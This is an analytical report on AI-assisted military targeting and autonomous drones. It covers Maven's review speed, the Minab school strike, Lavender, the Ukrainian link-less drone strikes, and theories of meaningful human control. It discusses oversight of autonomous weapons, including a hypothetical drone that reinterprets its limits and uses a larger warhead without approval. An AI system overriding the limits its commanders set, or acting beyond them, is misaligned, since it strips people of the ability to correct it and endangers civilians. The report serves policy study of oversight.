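Maven speeds up a planning process that already involved many people. According to Defense One, intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and a "no strike" list of places such as schools. A weaponeer matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes. Other staff turn the results into a war plan and then into orders for individual units.

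The table shows the main decisions people make with Maven.

| Decision | What the person can inspect | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or correct a label | The image, and data from other sensors | How often the labels are wrong |
| Select a target | A map that also covers friendly forces and civilians | Whether the screen shows how old each record is |
| Choose a unit to strike it | Ranked options with time, distance and fuel | How the software weighs these factors |
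| Order the strike | The target, the chosen unit and any legal advice | How many people review the order, and for how long |

A military can also link these steps more closely. *Special Report*, an article by Rozouvan for the defence publisher Janes, describes trials in which a soldier approved a target on a phone or tablet and passed it on. In another example from Palantir, the platform messages an aircraft's fire control computer directly, and the pilot confirms the engagement by releasing the missile. The pilot could refuse, but may know much less about the target than the person who approved it. A Palantir executive told Janes that the military decides how far to automate targeting, within legal bounds.

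Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, promised in March 2026 that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to Briefly's *The Pentagon Is Using Palantir AI to Bomb Thousands of Targets*. His promise is compatible with both the second level of Sharkey's scale, where an officer chooses among a program's targets, and the third, where the officer approves the program's single choice. An officer can slip from the second level to the third by always clicking the top item in the list.

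### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). CSIS says the number was more than 1,000, ten times what was possible before Maven.

One person approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have 86 seconds for each. With 20 reviewers on duty around the clock and one assigned to each target, they would have 29 minutes per target. If three of them had to check every target separately, that would fall to just under 10 minutes.

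Central Command has not published the number of reviewers. The closest evidence comes from US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many of those 2,000 people were probably collecting and moving data rather than judging targets, so replacing them didn't necessarily reduce the time for review by a factor of 100. But a smaller cell has fewer people handling data by hand, who sometimes notice that something is wrong with it.

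Staff may also have checked many targets before the war. US officials had been developing potential targets in Iran for several years, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. If 20 people had worked on the first 1,000 targets eight hours a day for four weeks, they would have had about four and a half hours for each. But officials reportedly added hundreds of locations to the potential target lists in the weeks before the attack, so staff had more targets to check in less time.

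The average pace then slowed. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 342 a day. A single approver would have had just over four minutes for each. But targets found during the war, such as a missile launcher that has just moved, can't have had a long review beforehand. An officer with four minutes for a new target may be worse off than one with 86 seconds to confirm a target that colleagues studied for hours.

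The 86-second figure therefore doesn't show that the review was careless. But an earlier check isn't a guarantee, because the target may have changed since.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Reports in March gave higher totals of at least 165 (Michigan Public, 2026) and at least 175 (Turse, 2026, in *Pentagon Report*).

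The school building was once inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that it was walled off from the compound sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. The school was still fewer than 100 yards from the base, but it had its own website and was active on social media. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the school had separate entrances by early 2016 and that an outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017.

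There is strong evidence that the United States fired the missile. A preliminary military assessment found the US at fault, according to an unnamed official quoted by Michigan Public, and Turse reports that the assessment described a "targeting error". In July, an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer found that the administration had still not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck.

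Press accounts agree that the intelligence was old but differ on why nobody corrected it. Defense One reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed that the building had been separated from the base, and that Central Command then failed to validate the agency's data. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but nobody saw the note because the relevant systems weren't connected. Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) cites CNN as reporting that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was outdated. Press TV is an Iranian state outlet with an interest in the story, so its wording deserves caution.

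The last two accounts describe different failures. If the note never reached the people choosing targets, they had no chance to act on it. If they saw a warning and bypassed it, they had a choice and made it badly. Both could be true, since a general warning that a record is old doesn't show that a particular building has become a school. Connecting the databases would address the first failure, and the software could address the second by blocking an old target from going forward until someone had looked at a recent image.

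### Did AI contribute?

Officials told The New York Times in March that the error behind the Iran school strike was probably human and unlikely to have resulted from new technology. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same view from its own sources. But in September, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that Pentagon investigators had found that outdated intelligence, stale satellite imagery and reliance on AI-assisted targeting all contributed. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has also said that militaries decide how to use its tools, according to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline.

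These statements could both be true. Software that correctly copies an old record hasn't malfunctioned, but it can help people act on the record before anyone updates it. The September account is stronger evidence than the March one because it describes the findings of a longer inquiry. It is still a second-hand account of an unpublished document, so AI's contribution is plausible but not established.

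The Pentagon has for months not released the findings of its probe into the Iran school strike. Lawmakers say the investigating officer submitted an initial report in April and that Central Command has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported on demands for its release. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers had ruled out publication before 3 November. O'Connor reported on 26 November that the findings were still unreleased.

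More time would not necessarily have saved the school. Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was a military target unless they compared new satellite photos with old ones. It is unclear whether anyone asked for such a comparison.

Suppose a target list contains 1,000 buildings that analysts last examined ten years ago, and that 0.5% of such buildings change use each year. About 49 of the records will now be wrong. Reviewers who see only the old files will approve all 49, even if they spend 86 minutes on each instead of 86 seconds. If comparing old and new images takes half an hour per building, 20 analysts could check the whole list in 25 hours, a small delay for a war that officials had spent several years preparing for.

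### Fire Factory and Lavender

Israel's military was using similar software before the war with Iran. In July 2023, Bloomberg's Marissa Newman described a system called Fire Factory. It takes targets the military has already approved, calculates munition loads, ranks the targets, assigns thousands of them to aircraft and drones, and proposes a schedule. An Israeli colonel told Bloomberg that work that once took hours now took minutes, "with a few more minutes for human review". The military said people vet and approve individual targets and raid plans.

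Fire Factory is used after targets are approved, so its mistakes would be different, such as assigning a bomb too large for a crowded street. A few minutes may be enough to notice that a plan sends too many aircraft to one area. But five minutes for 1,000 targets leaves 0.3 seconds each, which is too short for anyone to check every munition load.

Lavender works at an earlier stage and identifies people. In a 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told Abraham that a sample check had found it right about 90% of the time. They said they often spent 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. If the 90% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants, and checking that a target was male would not have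 ruled out the men among them.

The Israeli military replied that it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions and the military's own restrictions.

The military's reply mostly describes the rules, while the officers described what they did in practice. The officers' accounts agree on many details, but they are anonymous, and Kahn and colleagues doubt them. Still, the officers' claim of a 20-second check is more specific than anything in the reply, and the military could answer it by publishing how long reviews took.

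### The commanders and their critics

Commanders argue that the software gives people better information and more time to think about it. Drew Cukor, the first director of Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. They also couldn't look at most of what they collected. A satellite company told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images. Satellite images now reach commanders in minutes instead of hours, with possible targets already marked, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. The article quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, as saying that continuing to work in the old way would be "the most risky course of action".

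This is a reasonable argument, but it depends on what commanders do with the time they save. By Cukor's figures, an analyst who spent an hour on a target would have spent 58 minutes gathering data and two analysing it. If software cuts the gathering to two minutes, the analyst can study the same target for 58 minutes, or process 15 targets an hour and give each the same two minutes of analysis. Only the first makes the review more careful. CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour, but gives no error rates to support this.

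Critics think that militaries have chosen the second option. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that armed forces use these systems mainly to produce as many valuable targets as possible, and that operators have an "exceedingly small" window for reviewing them. Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, and Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House worry about automation bias. Amaral fears that approval could become "a mere formality". The Opinio Juris article adds that regularly using these systems can make civilian harm seem normal.

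The critics mostly infer poor review from high speed, which weakens their case because armed forces also struck the wrong buildings when planning was slow. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The United States said that planners had misidentified the building and that their databases still showed the embassy at its old address. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it simply copies existing practice.

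Minab fits Lewis's description well. On the published evidence, people could have rejected the school as a target, and they didn't have to review a fixed building in seconds. They lacked either the information that would have made them reject it or the willingness to act on a warning. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British think tank RUSI, likewise attributes the strike to faulty historical data and argues that commanders and analysts remain accountable however much of the work they automate. But we can't tell from one strike how well people reviewed the other 13,000 targets.

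### Evidence that would settle the argument

The share of targets that reviewers reject would be informative but ambiguous. A rejection rate of 1% could mean that the software is excellent or that reviewers would approve almost any target it suggested. Average review times are also ambiguous, because a reviewer can look at a screen for ten minutes without opening the key image.

As with Canada's APWE, planting errors would give a clearer answer. Supervisors could add 20 false targets to a training list of 1,000 and count how many the reviewers reject. If they caught 15, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would be about 51% to 91%; if they caught two, it would be about 1% to 32%. The false targets would have to include buildings whose files look convincing but are out of date, because those most resemble Minab. Comparing teams with and without Maven on the same list would show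 whether the software improved their judgment or only their speed. The Air Force's experiments with AI planning tools compared people and software in this way, but they tested whether a plan would work rather than whether its target was legitimate.

Tests in training can't replace checks after real strikes. Lewis argues that checking the results matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision. To learn from them, a military needs to record which software suggested a target, how old the evidence was, what the reviewer opened and whether the reviewer changed anything. The US military may not record even the first of these. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes. If that is true, even with a complete count of civilian deaths,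 no one could tell whether AI had made strikes safer or more dangerous.

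## What control remains after an autonomous weapon is launched?

An officer using Maven can cancel a strike until an aircraft releases its weapon. Some drones fly for an hour or more after launch, so their operators could in principle cancel a strike during the flight, but only if an order can still reach the drone. If it can't, the operator's only control is the limits they set before launch.

### Why an order may not arrive

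In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio signals that drone pilots depend on. Distance can also break the link, because hills and the curve of the Earth block radio signals. Over flat ground, a 10-metre mast can reach a drone flying at a height of 50 metres from up to about 42 kilometres away. The Molniya-2, a cheap Russian attack drone, can fly up to 80 kilometres, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. A satellite link works at that distance, but a Molniya with one and better cameras costs about $5,000, compared with about $300 for the original model.

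Events can move too fast for an operator to intervene, even over a perfect link. For example, an operator who notices a child beside the target two seconds before impact will probably not react in time.

Some designers leave out the link altogether. Ukrainian specialists found mobile-phone modems in examples of the V2U, another Russian attack drone, from June and July 2025, but found no modem or other means of communication in those from October and November. Without a link, the enemy has no signal to jam, but nobody can call the drone back. A fibre-optic cable also resists jamming and keeps the operator in control, but it adds weight and limits the drone's range.

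### Following a target or searching for one

Molniya and V2U drones may both finish an attack without operator control, but their operators know very different things about what the drones will hit.

The operator of a standard Molniya sees the target on video, chooses it and locks onto it. If the link then fails, the software keeps steering towards the object by following its contrast and movement. CSIS notes that the software doesn't recognise what the object is. If the target drives behind a bus, the drone might follow the bus instead.

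The V2U searches for a target itself, using an image-recognition program trained to detect vehicles, infrastructure and people. Nobody has seen the particular vehicle or person it will attack. According to CSIS, seven V2Us left their planned route in May 2025 after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS treats this as evidence that the drones selected targets as a group. But V2Us recovered in the following two months still had modems, so an operator might have redirected the seven.

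### Calling off an attack

A loitering munition is a drone that circles until its operator or its software finds a target, then dives into it. Circling gives the operator time to reconsider. The operator of Anduril's Altius, for example, can reportedly abort after the drone has found a possible target. Operators can abort only while the communications link works, so designers must decide what the drone does if the link fails.

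A drone that loses its link to the operator can abandon the attack, continue towards the last target the operator chose, or start a search of its own. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could continue towards a chosen target, according to Just Security. Abandoning the attack is usually safest for bystanders, but it lets anyone with a jammer defeat the weapon. If the drone continues, jamming prevents the operator from calling off the attack.

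If the link fails when a drone is 500 metres from a parked lorry and flying towards it at 30 metres per second, and the drone continues its attack, it will hit the lorry about 17 seconds later. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 230 metres in that time, so a family driving well clear of the lorry when the operator last looked could be beside it at impact. If the drone starts a search instead, it could attack an hour after the operator last looked.

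### The limits an operator can set

Before launch, an operator or commander can restrict what the weapon attacks, where, for how long and in what numbers, and can set conditions for aborting the attack.

**Target type.** Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, attacks objects that emit radar signals. Some civilian ships and airports have radars, but a drone programmed to attack "trucks" or "people" could mistake far more civilians for targets.

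A limit on the area where a drone may attack is only as accurate as the drone's navigation. If the drone's estimate of its position can be wrong by 500 metres in any direction, a drone ordered to stay within a one-kilometre square could attack anywhere in an area of nearly four square kilometres.

**Duration.** The French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde points out in Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026) that an anti-personnel mine is an autonomous weapon, since it explodes when someone steps on it. Soldiers choose where to lay a mine, but it may still work decades later, when they have no idea who walks there. A drone's battery or fuel limits its search to minutes or hours.

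A commander can control how many drones to launch. Three drones sent against three known trucks leave no extras, but if the commander sends ten, the other seven may go on searching and find something nobody knew about.

A drone could abort its attack by crashing in an empty field if it finds no target by a deadline, strays outside its area, or detects people close to the target. The last condition depends on the software recognising people, including those under a roof or a tree.

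An invented example shows how these limits work together. A surveillance crew sees three military trucks and no civilian ones in a square one kilometre across. A commander launches a drone that will attack any truck there. The drone takes 10 minutes to arrive and searches for up to 10 more, so it may attack as late as 20 minutes after the crew last looked. On average, one civilian truck enters the square every five hours. A square five kilometres across has a boundary five times as long, so suppose that one enters it every hour. If civilian trucks arrive independently, the chance that at least one has entered within those 20 minutes is about 6% for the smaller square and 28% for the larger one.

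| Time since the last look | 1-km square | 5-km square |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 6% | 28% |
| 2 hours | 33% | 86% |

The commander gives the same order in all four cases, but in the last one it will probably expose a civilian truck to attack. These figures also assume that the crew missed nothing at the start, which is much harder to ensure over 25 square kilometres than over one.

If one civilian truck has joined the three military ones, a single drone that picks at random has a 25% chance of attacking it. Four drones that each pick a different truck are certain to attack it. If better software rejected 90% of civilian trucks, the chance that it would accept as a target at least one of those entering the larger square in two hours would fall from 86% to 18%. But the commander would then be relying on the software's accuracy instead of on knowledge of the area.

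### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist about a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine. SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered 'Terminator' Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) relays his account. Ten quadcopters flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to "Terminator mode", in which their software searched for targets and attacked them. They had no link to an operator and sent back no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Crews then flew ordinary drones over the area and found that the quadcopters had killed or destroyed targets including "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

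On this account, the area was almost the only limit, since Kokhanovskyy described no restriction on what the drones could attack within it. Several of the ten drones are also unaccounted for. They may have missed, hit the same truck or struck something that the later inspection didn't find.

Kokhanovskyy is the only named source for the test. Ukraine's defence ministry did not comment, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the government has not confirmed it. No footage shows the drones hitting anyone. People inferred afterwards that the drones had caused the deaths, in a place where many other weapons were in use. The date is also uncertain, because Small Wars Journal puts the test in about mid-2024, but SOFX places it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and Ukraine's main counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023.

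Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest. dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* reports that he blames the project's lack of progress on existing restrictions. Ukraine reportedly bans AI in the final stage of attacks on people, and he would like to work without that rule. But inventing a test that embarrasses the government would be unlikely to help him win its business. The test probably took place, but nobody has shown publicly what the software detected or why it attacked.

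Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that one academic concluded the test must have shown that drones are more effective with humans in the loop. If the academic inferred this from Ukraine's decision not to repeat the test, the inference is weak, because the ban would explain that decision equally well. Ukrainian officials have since been discussing with companies whether to relax the ban.

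The test may not have been the first of its kind either. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating fighters in Libya without a data link, though the manufacturer disputes that the drones were autonomous.

### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026), in the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, cites Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators. They say that operators had programmed the drone to fly to that station and that its software chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks, once it was close. The drone hit a wall on the way and exploded.

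Some of the evidence that software chose the target is much stronger than the rest. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that forensic analysis showed the drone had no link to an operator. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that it flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. These findings are evidence against a live pilot, but they don't establish that software chose the target, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need a radio either.

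Investigators also reported finding an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer that can run image-recognition software. But a drone might use such a computer only to navigate, by comparing the ground below with stored images. The best evidence is the program, which Ukrainian officials said they could read because the computer had no encryption. They said the code showed which objects the software had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

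The New York Times did not confirm all of this. Its reporters saw debris from two other drones that had failed to explode and photographed the computers inside, and Nvidia confirmed the model from the photographs. Meduza notes that the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The account of the code comes from Ukrainian officials, whose country is a party to the war. The account is probably right, because it is detailed and fits the absence of a link, but outside experts have not published an examination of the code.

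Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. This seems to conflict with CSIS's own study, which says Russia kept developing its use of the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties".

Even on the Ukrainian account, the software did not single out the three people, who died because the drone failed to clear a building on its way to something else. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". But they also selected a petrol station in a city, where anyone could have expected civilians, so a tighter limit on the area would not have helped.

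### Are limits set in advance enough?

The main argument for relying on such limits is that soldiers already do so with other weapons. A gunner can't recall an artillery shell, yet few people would say the gunner has no control over it. The commander checks the target, considers who is nearby and takes responsibility for firing. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes, but rejects, the view that a commander who launches a drone is responsible in the same way. Some experts told Kramer that weapons with AI may be safer than shells because the software can examine a target before striking, though not always perfectly.

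The comparison with artillery is weaker for a weapon that searches for its targets. A shell usually lands within a minute or two, near a point someone chose, so the gunner knows where to check, though not exactly who will be there. A searching drone may strike anything its software accepts as a target, anywhere in its search area and at any time before its deadline. The person launching it has to predict everything that might enter the area and how the software will classify it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz doubts that anyone can do this for machine-learning systems, which can behave in ways their designers didn't foresee.

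Some changes after launch matter even where there are no civilians. It becomes illegal to attack a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. Limits on where and when the weapon operates cannot exclude such a person, and a drone that attacks everything it sees would kill them.

Limits set before launch can still give a commander enough control in favourable conditions. If a Harpy searches for ten minutes over a stretch of sea where surveillance shows only enemy warships, the commander knows nearly as much about what it will hit as a gunner would. The commander knows much less if a drone searches for trucks around a town for two hours. The objection that nobody can foresee what will enter the area is therefore strong for wide areas, long searches and common kinds of target, but fairly weak for small areas, short searches and rare kinds of target.

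Narrow limits often make the weapon less useful. Suppose a scout saw three trucks 20 minutes ago, and they may have driven off at 30 kilometres per hour. To cover everywhere they could be, a drone would have to search a circle with a radius of 10 kilometres, or about 314 square kilometres. A commander who limits the search to one square kilometre will often find nothing. Pressure to widen the limits is therefore likely to be greatest when commanders know least about the target. They also have good reason to want drones that need no pilot, because pilots have become prime targets in Ukraine, as Kramer notes.

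Commanders may also struggle to learn whether their limits worked. Small Wars Journal warns that a weapon without a link may leave no operator logs or video. The crews who inspected the ground near Bakhmut could count the dead but could not tell what the software had detected. A drone could store its last images, but the explosion may destroy them, and if the drone fails to explode, the enemy may recover it first. In Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian investigators, rather than the Russians who launched the drone, read its code.

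## What would make human control meaningful?

A commander who sets a drone's limits and then loses contact with it has some control over what it attacks, and so does an officer who approves a strike after glancing at the plan. Since 2013, campaigners, philosophers and armed forces have argued about how much control is enough, usually under the name "meaningful human control".

An invented case helps to compare their answers. An officer is planning a strike on a weapons store 40 metres from an occupied house. The software proposes a 250-pound bomb, and the officer confirms that the house should survive. While the officer is on the phone to a lawyer, another mission takes the last small bombs, and the software substitutes a 2,000-pound one. The target and the "approve" button look the same as before. The officer presses the button, and the bomb kills the family in the house.

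### Where the phrase came from

The British campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase, according to UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute. The group was responding to a 2011 doctrine note from Britain's Ministry of Defence. The note described an unmanned aircraft that searches for a type of target and reports to a supervisor. Letting it fire without asking would be "only a small technical step", the ministry wrote, and could be legal. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) calls instead for meaningful human control over every individual attack, with at least three requirements:

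- The operator and the planners have enough information about the target area, the mission's aims, the reason for suggesting a particular target, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects.
- A human operator takes a positive action to start the attack.
- The people who assess the information and carry out the attack are accountable for the outcome.

The officer in the bomb example took a positive action by pressing the button but lacked the required information about the weapon's effects. Control in this sense therefore covers the choice of weapon as well as the target. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) quotes the group as saying that control includes "when, where and how weapons are used".

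Article 36 (2016) starts from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control, and that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", has no real control. The group also expanded its requirements, asking for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information, timely judgment with a chance to intervene, and accountability that extends to the people who produce and maintain the system.

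The group insists on control over individual attacks because the laws of war require commanders to make certain judgments about each one. If a commander could treat a week of strikes across a province as a single attack, one set of judgments at the start would cover them all. The group fears that autonomous weapons will encourage commanders to define "attack" this broadly.

Critics object that "meaningful" is vague. The group replies that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until somebody defined them. That is fair, but the group lists the kinds of information an operator needs without settling the hard question of how much of each is enough.

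### Two conditions from philosophy

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more general definition. According to *Human-controllable AI* (2025), it derives from a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds, roughly, that people are morally responsible for what they do if the process behind their decision responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for machines, called tracking and tracing.

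Tracking means that the system's behaviour varies with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. One way to test this is to change a reason and see whether the system's choice changes. In the bomb example, the officer wanted a small bomb because of the family next door. The software substituted the large bomb because of a shortage and would have done the same if the house next door had been empty, so it failed to track the officer's reason.

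But a system can satisfy the tracking condition even when it makes a change the operator doesn't know about. Suppose the software could substitute only weapons with the same or a smaller blast. Any substitution would then be consistent with the officer's reason, even if the officer never noticed it.

It also matters whose reasons the system tracks. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can follow the reasons of the nearest person perfectly and still fail to follow those of people further away. If the artillery system AFATDS kept obeying an ammunition limit after the supply convoy had arrived, it would be following the instruction a staff officer entered but not the commander's reason for it. The paper also reports an argument that the reasons must be good ones, not just whatever moves the person in charge. On that view, a weapon that carried out a commander's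 wish for revenge would not be under meaningful human control.

Tracing requires that at least one person involved in the system's design or use understands what it can do and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for it. This person need not be the operator. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) explains that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had in mind systems that many people build and run, and that it is enough if some of them meet the conditions.

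This makes tracing easy to satisfy in the bomb example. An engineer who knows that the software substitutes bombs when stocks run out understands the system, even though the officer who approved the strike did not. But *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) quotes a stricter condition from the 2018 paper. A person must both understand and endorse the system's actions, and a system without such a person is not under meaningful control "no matter how intelligent and reason-responsive" it may be. The engineer endorsed a general rule about shortages without ever seeing the house.

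Endorsing a rule seems to count as endorsing whatever follows from it when the person could foresee what kind of result the rule would produce. An engineer who allowed only substitute bombs with a smaller blast endorsed something definite, but one who allowed any available bomb did not, because the effect could range from a broken window to a destroyed street.

### Control spread across many people

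The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof argues that militaries spread control across the whole targeting process, so it is a mistake to look for one person who has it. *Command Responsibility* (2021) cites Ekelhof's complaint that abstract ideas about human supervision have little value unless they address how armed forces actually work. In a planned strike, the pilot relies on the work of intelligence staff, weaponeers, lawyers and a commander. If control depended only on what the pilot understood when releasing the weapon, even an excellently planned strike would count as uncontrolled.

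*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) similarly argues that people should control a drone swarm's mission, including its purpose, its limits and any classification with moral weight, and be able to intervene where feasible, but don't have to direct every movement.

Lena Trabucco, another legal scholar, gives such an account in three articles for the journal International Law Studies, one each on developers, commanders and operators. Trabucco's summary in Just Security, *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, describes control as a series of human judgments. Developers choose the training data and design the display. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon, where, for how long and against what. Operators guide the weapon, observe it and end an engagement that is going wrong. Trabucco thinks operators have the least control of the three in some ways. They get tired,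 trust the machine too much and may have to make decisions faster than any person can. If the display hides uncertainty or limits the override, their power to intervene becomes "more symbolic than substantive".

Evidence on automation bias and crews' reaction times supports this view of operators. It would be a mistake to make the last person in the chain responsible for catching everything earlier people missed.

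But the bomb example is hard for any account of distributed control. The weaponeer, the lawyer and the officer all worked carefully, but on a bomb that was no longer in the plan. Something similar may have happened before the strike on the school at Minab, where two organisations apparently failed to catch an outdated record. When several people each control a part, someone also has to check that their decisions are still consistent. Trabucco addresses some of this by asking states to specify who makes each judgment and when, and by making commanders responsible for overseeing updates. In the bomb example, though, nobody had updated the program, and the software made an ordinary substitution between two human decisions.

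### Command instead of control

Some military researchers want to replace "control" with "command". In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposed that commanders write "advance control directives" before they deploy an autonomous system, setting out what the machine may do in a range of situations. These are modeled on advance care directives, in which patients state what treatment they would accept if they could no longer speak for themselves.

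In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose giving the machine more freedom. They start from mission command, a philosophy common in Western armies, in which commanders state a mission's purpose and limits and let subordinates decide how to achieve it. They argue that meaningful human control amounts to micromanagement, that it gives up much of the speed that makes autonomy useful, and that it depends on radio links an enemy can jam.

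Their only worked case is a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The vehicle offers the commander three routes, and the commander chooses one with some cover. The vehicle must report if its risk of detection rises, and send a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the way around it adds 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through at first. It takes the detour anyway, because the commander wanted above all to save the soldier. The commander receives the message later and approves.

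This is a good argument for some freedom. If a human driver stopped at the tree and waited for the radio to work, the soldier might die, and few commanders would praise the driver for obeying.

But that case is easy, because the detour exceeds the limit by less than a minute on a 40-minute journey and the commander can still call the vehicle back when the message arrives. Suppose instead that a drone is allowed to use only its small warhead near houses, loses its link, and finds that the small warhead won't destroy the target. If it applies the same reasoning as the vehicle, it may use the large warhead because it infers that the commander's real aim was to destroy the target. The commander could then approve or object only after the explosion.

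The fictional order is also ambiguous because it requires the vehicle to send a recommendation without specifying whether to wait for an answer. Human subordinates settle such questions from training and long acquaintance with their commander. Hepworth and colleagues accept that nobody has yet worked out how to give machines a comparable understanding. Until someone does, Devitt's version looks safer for weapons, because the machine would have no authority to reinterpret its limits. Its weakness is that someone must anticipate problems such as the fallen tree.

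### Judgment instead of control

The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* describes this as a flexible standard based on the simple rule that humans retain full responsibility for lethal decisions. The best argument for this standard is that people can have control without exercising judgment. Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026) makes this point, although not to defend US policy. Judgment means examining the circumstances of the case to decide whether the target is lawful, and a person who approves a target by reflex has not done that.

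People can also exercise judgment without controlling each shot. Suppose a ship's captain confirms that no airliners are nearby, sees 12 missiles approaching and switches the defences to automatic. The captain has made a considered decision about the use of force, and the ship might sink if the captain had to approve each shot separately. Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, goes further, arguing that autonomous weapons with responsible design and suitable control measures can make the use of force more ethical.

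In the bomb example, the officer's judgment was careful and correct, but it made no difference because nothing tied the approval to the bomb the officer had judged. Article 36 had already observed that people need some form of control to act on their legal judgments. They also need judgment to use that control, since a working "cancel" button is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to cancel. Armed forces therefore need both judgment and control, and the choice between the two words matters less than whether an approval lapses when the plan changes.

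### An attempt to score control

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, October 2026) tries to quantify meaningful human control by scoring cyber weapons from 0 to 1 on five dimensions and adding the scores using fixed weights.

| Dimension | Weight | What earns a full score |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | 0.25 | Documents describe the system's behaviour across all its conditions of use |
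| Predict | 0.25 | The state can list the possible targets in advance |
| Override | 0.30 | A designated operator can abort at any time |
| Time | 0.10 | Hours or more pass between an action becoming visible and becoming irreversible |
| Audit | 0.10 | Logs survive, and an outside body can review them |

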